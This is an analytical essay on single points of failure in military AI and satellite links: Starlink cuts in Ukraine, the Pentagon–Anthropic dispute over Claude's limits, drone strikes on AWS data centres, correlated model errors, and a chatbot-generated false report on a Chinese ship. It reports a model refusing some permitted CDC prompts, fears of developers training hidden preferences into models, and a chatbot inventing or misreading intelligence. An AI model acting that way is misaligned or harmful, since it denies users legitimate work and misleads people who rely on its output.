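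The reported cut at Kherson that September was more serious, because it removed service that troops were already using. In a Reuters investigation carried in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), three people familiar with the order say that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko's summary in *Reuters*. The cut disrupted drones and artillery and upset a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, though Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson that November. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. The account is detailed and plausible, but it rests largely on anonymous sources.

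Ukraine has also asked for such cuts. Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals on the black market, and their commanders used them to watch drone video and direct individual soldiers by radio or text message. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) suggests that Kyiv and SpaceX hesitated to act because Ukraine's own troops had even more unverified terminals. Then Russia began fitting large numbers of terminals to attack drones. By the end of January 2026 a new restriction was blocking the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 km/h, according to The Insider, and within days only registered terminals worked in Ukraine.

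The block hampered Russian forces, but less than the first announcements implied. A Ukrainian government communications centre claimed that Russian assaults had stopped. Russia's defence ministry claimed after two weeks that the block had not affected its drone troops. Officers at the front gave more mixed accounts in The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*. One said assaults had slowed, others had noticed no change, and a drone operator expected the block to "only buy us a few weeks". Some Ukrainian soldiers who had not registered their private terminals also lost service.

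That October, a speed limit affected Ukraine's own drones, which used Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink. On the 14th, officials said that terminals had stopped working above 160 km/h without warning. One corps told Reuters that connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h while "the drones kept moving" (*Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, The Straits Times, 2026). The threshold then fell to between 60 and 80 km/h before rising again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

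Accounts of who restricted the service conflicted. Musk wrote that the US government owns Starshield and that the military and the president decide its limits. Bloomberg reported that this describes only one of two services sold under that name. The other runs on SpaceX's own satellites, and a source told Bloomberg that SpaceX had restricted the connections. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, another Reuters report, published in the Straits Times, cited two American officials and a Western one for the claim in its title. *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), from the news site h.ua, reported that the White House referred to a "technical malfunction". President Trump said that he had given no such order and was "not even sure" that service had stopped. Four days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict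 Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the decision to Musk.

A malfunction seems the least likely of these explanations. Ukrainians kept reporting a cap of 161 km/h, or 100 miles per hour, and a random fault would be unlikely to produce a round number and stay at it for days. This suggests that someone set the cap, but it doesn't show who. The rival accounts of an order from the White House and a decision by Musk could both be partly true. The timing made Ukrainians suspicious, because Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop bombing Russian oil refineries.

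In November President Zelensky again complained of "systematic speed restrictions". SpaceX told Altman, "There has been no change" (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). A Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, gave a more modest and more believable account, citing two Ukrainian military sources who said units were losing more drones, cancelling some missions and finding it harder to intercept Russian drones. On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister said speed limits remained.

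### Which AI functions depend on the link

A lost link does not switch off all the AI in a force. The result depends on where each program runs.

Some software runs on a chip inside the drone and keeps working through an outage, as do the autopilot and any maps stored on board. Several Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules that let an operator mark a target on the video. The drone then steers itself over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

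When the link fails, programs in a distant data centre keep running but immediately stop being useful. A recognition model at headquarters has no new video to examine. Fusion software gets no fresh reports from the units that are cut off, and a language model can still draft plans but cannot send them. Shared maps are more dangerous, because a tablet at the front may go on displaying the last enemy positions it received, and an officer who doesn't notice the time stamp may take them for current.

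Human control usually depends on the link as well. Operators of sea drones use it to steer and to watch video "to classify targets", Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, explained in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). A drone flying at 120 km/h covers 330 to 670 metres in a dropout of 10 to 20 seconds, during which nobody can correct it or call it off. More capable onboard software makes the drone less dependent on the satellite. But it also means the drone can complete an attack after its commander can no longer cancel it, whereas SAC's bombers in 1961 had the safer default of turning back.

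Designers decide in advance whether a machine will stop, return, circle or continue when it receives no signal. The Navy's boats drifted, which was harmless in a test area off California but would leave them easy to capture or destroy in contested waters.

### Telling a fault from an attack or a decision

A user whose terminal stops working sees much the same thing whether the cause is a broken cable, a jammer, a crashed server, an intruder or an order from the owner. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why this is awkward. Write $A$ for an attack, $F$ for an ordinary fault and $S$ for silence on the link. Then

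$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(F\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid F)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(F)}$$

The left side is the odds of attack against fault once the link has gone silent, and the last fraction is the odds beforehand. The middle fraction compares how well each cause explains the silence. It is about 1 because both explain it equally well, so silence alone leaves the odds unchanged. To use invented numbers, an officer who would have put the odds at 1 to 99 in a calm week still thinks an attack very unlikely. If he already thought the two equally likely because enemy forces were massing, he now sees an even chance that the enemy has begun its attack. In either case, he now has to act on what he believed before the outage.

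Further evidence helps, though it can mislead. Suppose the second officer hears that customers abroad are also offline, and judges this ten times as likely after a fault as after an attack. His estimate of an attack falls from 50% to about 9%. That reasoning would have led him to the right answer in July 2025, but to the wrong one on the morning of the KA-SAT attack, when German and French customers were also offline.

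The operator of the network usually knows more, but its explanation may come late or serve its own interests.

| Event | What users noticed first | Explanation offered | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA-SAT, February 2022 | Modems went offline and stayed off | Viasat described an intrusion | A suspected "cyber event" within days, details after five weeks |
| Kherson, September 2022 | Terminals failed on part of the front | Reuters' sources described an order from Musk, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate | Nearly three years later |
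| Starlink, July 2025 | Terminals failed along the whole front | SpaceX blamed its core software | The same night, once service was mostly back |
| Starshield, October 2026 | Links dropped on fast-moving drones | Officials, Musk and anonymous sources contradicted one another | Still in dispute in December |

Ukraine's allies also lacked a clear explanation in October 2026. Britain's defence secretary visited the Pentagon that week and said it was "not yet clear to us" what had happened. Associated Press' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) quotes a European official who said Kyiv had received no clear explanation. When the BBC asked Zelensky in November whether the White House was responsible, he replied, "Technically, it's SpaceX. Politically—I don't know", according to UA.News' *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from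 the U.S. regarding Starshield*.

The cause of an outage matters because each cause calls for a different response. After a software fault, it makes sense to wait and use other links. After an intrusion, the operator needs to isolate parts of the network, perhaps including parts that still work, and the intrusion may mean that an assault is coming. If the owner decided to cut the link, the government needs to call the company or an ally. A government that mistakes one cause for another can waste the first hours or accuse the wrong party. In a standoff between nuclear powers, it could also raise its alert level over a software fault, and the danger would be greater if the satellite served nuclear forces as well.

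An intruder can use remote controls to disguise an attack. Since February 2026, Starlink terminals in Ukraine have worked only if they are on the approved list. Anyone who could tamper with that list might disable selected terminals, and the result would at first look like the paperwork problem that some Ukrainian soldiers had. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the KA-SAT intruder did something similar by sending commands that the modems accepted as genuine.

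### Why the war did not widen

The KA-SAT attack came closest to drawing in other states. It damaged an American company's network and cut off customers inside NATO, which had said since 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger its mutual-defence clause. But the attack is not known to have killed anyone, and the damage was repairable. Western governments also took so long to blame Russia publicly that they had no need to respond in haste. By then they were already arming Ukraine and imposing sanctions on Russia over the invasion itself, so the formal accusation added little to the dispute. Ukraine did not have to work out why the link had failed, because Russian missiles and tanks were already attacking it.

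The outage of July 2025 ended too soon to change much, and SpaceX explained it the same night. It probably also cut off some Russian units that were using smuggled terminals, so neither side had an obvious advantage to exploit. When SpaceX cut off those Russian users in February 2026, a Russian speaker threatened the company's factories and satellites in a clip reproduced by TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. The Russian work that Altman described that November was on jamming the signal.

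Cuts to Ukraine's access weakened it, and it could hardly retaliate against a supplier it still needed. The cuts also harmed its relations with Washington, where senators opened inquiries. Musk said he refused coverage over Crimea to avoid escalation. He may have been right, but we can't know what the attack would have led to with coverage, and Ukrainian forces later struck the fleet repeatedly without causing the wider war he feared. His argument also assumes that a company owner should make that judgement instead of the governments involved.

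These cases are weak evidence that a satellite failure would be safe elsewhere. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting at full scale, so an unexplained loss of communications could not start a war between them, and both had learned to expect such losses. Forces facing each other in peacetime have less experience of these failures and more to lose from a wrong guess about the cause. If the August 2025 outage had cut off the Navy's boats near Taiwan during a confrontation, their operators would have spent most of an hour not knowing whether China had caused it.

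## One model supplier and a few data centres in the 2026 Iran war

SpaceX could cut off a Ukrainian unit within moments because the unit's signal passed through SpaceX's network. A company that supplies an AI model for a classified network may lose that control once it hands the model over, but the customer can still come to depend on the model. The US government learned this in 2026 during a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces reportedly used Claude to help choose targets. On the second day of the war Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

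### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven's image-recognition work, and Palantir leads its software development. It combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface, where users identify targets, compare ways to respond and track the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. The Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, all use it. Cameron Stanley said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Officers no longer have to switch between those systems, but they would lose more functions at once if Maven failed.

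Officials said that the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. They have said much less about Claude. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His remark confirms that Maven had used Claude, but not what Claude did there. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

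The details come from press reports with unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the attack, according to *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026). The Washington Post, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. That account doesn't show which of those steps Claude performed. The BBC's sources were more specific, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. They said analysts used Maven to review satellite images and drone video, and the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

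American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and three weeks later they were striking 300 to 500 a day. A strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation, still under way, had found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports that Al-Monitor cites, so an outdated record is a plausible cause. None of these accounts establishes whether Maven or Claude proposed the target.

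### The dispute over Claude's limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon received Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, through other companies' platforms. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

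On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to give way. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label the government normally applies to companies from hostile states. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Anthropic refused. Trump then announced his ban, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The military therefore went to war using Claude just after its leaders had called Anthropic a security risk.

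Michael made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In later court statements he gave two reasons for his distrust. He said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December, had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

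Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared, because a Claude model does not change once it is running on a Pentagon system, and the company cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The limits were set by contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government offered no evidence against this and, according to Lin's order, backed away from its claim that the company had a back door. It still argued, more narrowly, that Anthropic might secretly train its own preferences into a future model before delivering it.

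The narrower fear is harder to dismiss, because developers do train models to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public-health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that anyone meant to obstruct the agency. A headquarters could have the same problem with any company's model if nobody had tested the kind of request that the model refuses.

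Amodei defended the limits mainly by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the military makes military decisions. He said the exceptions he wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

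A commander can plan around a written limit he knows about before a war much more easily than around a refusal during one. In this respect Anthropic's position was less dangerous than Musk's reported decision to cut Starlink at Kherson. But the Pentagon also had a fair point, because nobody can foresee every emergency, and if a force has to phone a company for permission during an attack, that company has become part of its chain of command. It is unclear whether Anthropic asked for this, since the only evidence is Michael's account of the December meeting.

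Hegseth had used two different laws to exclude the company (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief), so two courts heard the case and reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation during a war |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
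| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design |
| What followed | An appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions but found that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

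The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, while other federal agencies can still use it. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant it. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven, because Lin also held that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

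### Replacing one model with another

Engineers can load a different model onto a server fairly quickly. They then have to connect it to Maven's databases and tools and rewrite its instructions, because two models often respond differently to the same wording. If a later program needs coordinates or a confidence level in a fixed format, they must also check that the new model produces it. Trade associations told Lin's court that some contractors would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

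The new model also needs permission to run on a classified network, which can take up to 18 months, though ExecutiveGov reports that Stanley's department is looking for ways to speed up approvals. Before a Claude model entered service, cloud companies and the Pentagon tested its security, gave it prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with earlier results and with human ones. They repeated these tests for each new version, because Anthropic cannot patch a model like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon will struggle to meet Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release without shortening the tests.

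Users also have to learn the new model. After a year with one model, an analyst has some idea of where it goes wrong, and has to start again with the next. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, and a more popular or faster model doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

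The change took longer than the government had planned. Hegseth's deadline expired at the end of August, and on 10 September Michael said about 90% of the work had moved. The Pentagon confirmed only in October, more than seven months after the ban, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said staff had still been using Claude for analysis and intelligence work the week before. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude had been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had switched months earlier, unless some smaller functions had stayed on Claude.

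Maven kept working during the change because the old model stayed in place until a new one was ready. Several civilian agencies had no such overlap. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the health department told staff three days later to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The court record contains no evidence that this affected the weapons. If the Pentagon had cut off Claude as abruptly, its analysts would have lost the tool just before the war.

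"The Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", Michael said in September, and he called this a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon now uses several models, but it has not reduced its dependence on Maven, and every replacement model that works inside Maven needs Palantir's software. It may also still depend partly on Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation under her review would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for military systems.

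### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon first said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day it acknowledged drone strikes, structural damage and disrupted power, Fortune (2026) reported. Iran said it had targeted the company's facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

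Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power supplies so that a fire or power cut should disable only one. The region in the Emirates had three zones, and the strikes took two offline. Separating the zones keeps β in the earlier common-cause formula low for ordinary accidents, but it does little against an enemy who knows the addresses and attacks several buildings on the same day. A back-up copy in Bahrain would not have been safe either.

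About 60 Amazon services failed in the region, including rented servers, file storage and databases. Other companies build their own services on these, so the failures spread to banking, payments, taxi apps, food delivery and business software. On 24 March Amazon said that drone activity had again disrupted its service in Bahrain, and that it was helping customers move to its servers elsewhere (Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026)). A bank can make that move if the law lets it keep its records abroad. A military headquarters would find it harder, because it would need enough working links to send the data out and then to use it remotely.

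No public evidence shows that the strikes interrupted any military function. The US military ran the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, and possibly other systems, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Amazon has data centres in many countries, so this work may not have been in the damaged buildings. American forces were still striking hundreds of targets a day three weeks later, so a serious and lasting loss of strike planning is unlikely. A smaller effect, for example on supply or office work, is possible.

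### Similar mistakes by different models

Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon well against another contract dispute or a technical failure at one company. It offers less protection against wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, using their results on two public leaderboards and in a test of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture. It was also greater between more accurate models, so a buyer who chooses the three best is more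 likely to get models that give the same wrong answer when they are wrong.

A small calculation shows the effect on an officer who asks two models the same question and trusts the answer if they agree. Write $e$ for the share of questions each model gets wrong, $j$ for the share that both get wrong and $a$ for the chance that two wrong answers match. The share of agreements that are wrong is then

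$$W = \frac{ja}{(1-2e+j)+ja}$$

The bracket in the denominator is the chance that both models are right. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, $j$ is 0.01, and with $a$ at one third, only about 0.4% of their agreements are wrong. Suppose instead that both tend to fail on the same hard questions, so that $j$ is 0.05, and take the study's figure of 0.6 for $a$. About 3.4% of their agreements are then wrong, roughly eight times as many. The second model is still worth having, since either alone is wrong 10% of the time, but it helps much less than the officer probably assumes.

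Apart from the 0.6, those numbers are invented, and the 60% can't be applied directly to Maven. Leaderboard questions and job applications are very different from satellite images and intercepted calls, and the Pentagon has since adopted newer models. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some are closer to the truth than others, and good models may choose those for sensible reasons. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to count three models as three independent sources, especially when they all use the same database. If a database still lists a school as a barracks, every model that uses the entry may repeat the mistake.

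The models may also share machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each rent out models from several developers, so a headquarters could buy from three companies and still run everything in one cloud region. Outsiders cannot tell how far this applies to the Pentagon's classified networks. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run large models. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes those chips and the ones that Google and Amazon design. Installed chips would keep working if a war closed TSMC's factories, but a force that lost data centres in the same war would struggle to replace those data centres.

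The Pentagon could reduce the risk from shared machines by running its models in different clouds and in places far apart. An officer trying to catch a false report would usually gain more from a new observation, such as a reconnaissance flight or a call to someone who can see the target, than from running a third model on the same file.

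## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report listed components of a nuclear weapons programme among the ship's cargo. The report was false, and the error came from an AI chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive published on 18 September. One analyst had passed on the chatbot's answer without checking it properly, and for a time was a single point of failure for everyone who relied on the report, even though no network or data centre had failed.

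### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's commando forces, and began with existing intelligence about the ship's cargo list. That intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). When the analyst asked a chatbot about it, the chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence (secret material from intercepted communications) and answered that the ship was carrying nuclear-weapons components.

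The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and circulated it (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

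CNN's sources were all anonymous, and not all of them vouched for every detail. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* lists how many sources vouched for each claim.

| Claim | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Aircraft were already in the air | Two |
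| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| AI tools had made up information elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One |

Four people's accounts are reasonable support for the central claim, though all four may have heard it from the same colleagues. The remark about a war is one person's guess at what China would have done.

### What remains unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also did not report the ship's destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so Iran is only the natural assumption. What the chatbot got wrong depends on the cargo. Many parts for a nuclear programme, such as vacuum pumps and special steels, also have ordinary industrial uses. The chatbot either misjudged the purpose of parts like these, which an engineer might have noticed, or made up components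 that were not on the manifest (a "hallucination"), which anyone who opened the manifest could have noticed.

The tool is also unidentified. CNN's sources could not say whether it was a commercial or government product, and a former senior official suggested that there is little difference, since the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several companies with Pentagon agreements that could have supplied it. Because the analyst used signals intelligence, either the chatbot ran on a classified network or the analyst pasted secret material into a system that should not have held it. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil as a possibility, but it is a weaker candidate because it began on unclassified networks.

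Nobody has published a date more exact than "spring", named the officials who found the error, or explained why they looked. The lack of an explanation is the most serious gap. If a compulsory review before every boarding caught the error, the same review would probably catch the next false report, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky and might miss the next one.

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* sensibly qualifies its lessons from the episode with "if true". By 20 September, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons had demanded an inquiry, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали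 расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). They asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the records.

Their letter does not confirm the incident. It refers to "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination", and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. All three senators hold senior positions on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, so they may have known more than they could write, but the letter gives no sign of it.

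Early claims that AI caused a military error also deserve some suspicion. After the strike on the Minab school, critics quickly blamed AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. Humans may also be partly to blame for the false report on the ship, since a person chose to circulate the chatbot's answer. Blaming the software would suit that person's superiors, as well as officials who think the Pentagon is adopting AI too fast.

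### How the doubts disappeared

Intelligence is of little use to a commander who cannot tell how reliable it is. Intelligence Community Directive 203 therefore requires analysts in American intelligence agencies to describe the quality of their sources, state how uncertain they are and separate evidence from their own judgement. It is unclear whether the directive covered this report, but as CNN's sources describe the episode, the analyst could have lost this information at two points.

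The first came when the chatbot combined its sources. A manifest, a web page and an intercepted conversation can each be wrong in a different way, and an answer in one smooth paragraph doesn't show which of them supports the important word. Combining sources can also hide how weak a conclusion is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manifest has a 90% chance of describing the real cargo. Suppose that, if it does, there is an 80% chance that the intercepted conversation concerns the same ship, and that if both hold, there is a 50% chance that the item is for nuclear weapons and not for a factory. The chance that the whole chain holds is

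$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$$

Directive 203's standard term for a probability between 20% and 45% is "unlikely". Yet each step sounds plausible, and a language model can easily turn the steps into a plain statement that the ship is carrying nuclear components.

The second opportunity came with the formatting. In a chat window, the analyst could see that the answer came from a machine, but the finished report looked like any other. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes it as the kind of document that military officials trust. They have had good reason to, because when a person fills in a standard report by hand, listing the sources and wording the judgement tends to expose an unsupported claim. An AI tool can produce the same headings and assured tone from a single unsupported sentence, so the format is no longer indirect evidence that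 somebody has done that work.

A report can seem better supported as it circulates. An officer who reads the original intelligence from Hawaii and then the analyst's report may think that two sources agree, when the second drew on the first. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. There is no evidence that this happened here, but news coverage did overstate the support for some details. A day after CNN's story, Ynet attributed the details about boarding teams and aircraft to all four sources, though only two had vouched for each.

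In the Minab strike, by contrast, a correct warning seems not to have reached the people who needed it. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst had left a note identifying the building as a school, but others missed it, and the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In the ship case, the doubt about the report may never have been written down.

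### Where someone could have caught the error

The simplest check would have been for the analyst to compare the chatbot's answer with the intelligence about the manifest. This might have taken minutes, but the analyst would have had to read the material that the chatbot was supposed to save them from reading. A second person could have made the same comparison before the report went out, but the published accounts mention no such reviewer. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

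The officers who received the report could have called the headquarters in Hawaii or asked a specialist in nuclear smuggling. But the claim would have seemed plausible to them, unlike the five-missile attack that Petrov doubted. The United States was at war with Iran partly over its nuclear programme, and a merchant ship carrying forbidden parts is roughly what real smuggling looks like.

Time pressure probably also made checking harder, because a ship can reach port before a boarding team reaches it. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and some long-serving intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said the technology also puts analysts under pressure to publish faster.

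Linking each important claim in a report to its original document would help more than labeling every report that AI helped to write, because readers could open the manifest entry or the intercept themselves. The direct sensor displays served a similar purpose in June 1980. A label might have prompted an earlier look in this case, since officials apparently learned of the chatbot only when they went back over the intelligence. But labels would become less useful as the tools spread, because readers soon ignore a warning that appears on everything.

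The senators want standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That is unrealistic, since analysts circulated errors long before they used AI. A more realistic rule would require someone other than a report's author to read the underlying evidence before anyone uses force because of the report.

### Automation bias in two experiments

Automation bias is the obvious explanation for the analyst's mistake. Two related experiments have measured it with a military task. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the first in 2022 and published it in 2024. Their 9,000 participants were adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and city-dwellers in China and Russia. For the second, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and reported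 the results in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and its suggestions were right or wrong at random.

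In the nine-country survey, automation bias resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those with more experience judged it more accurately. The survey offers less evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Across the full sample, people were also more likely to change their answer if they had heard the adviser was well tested.

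To match the cadets on age and education, Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the first survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |

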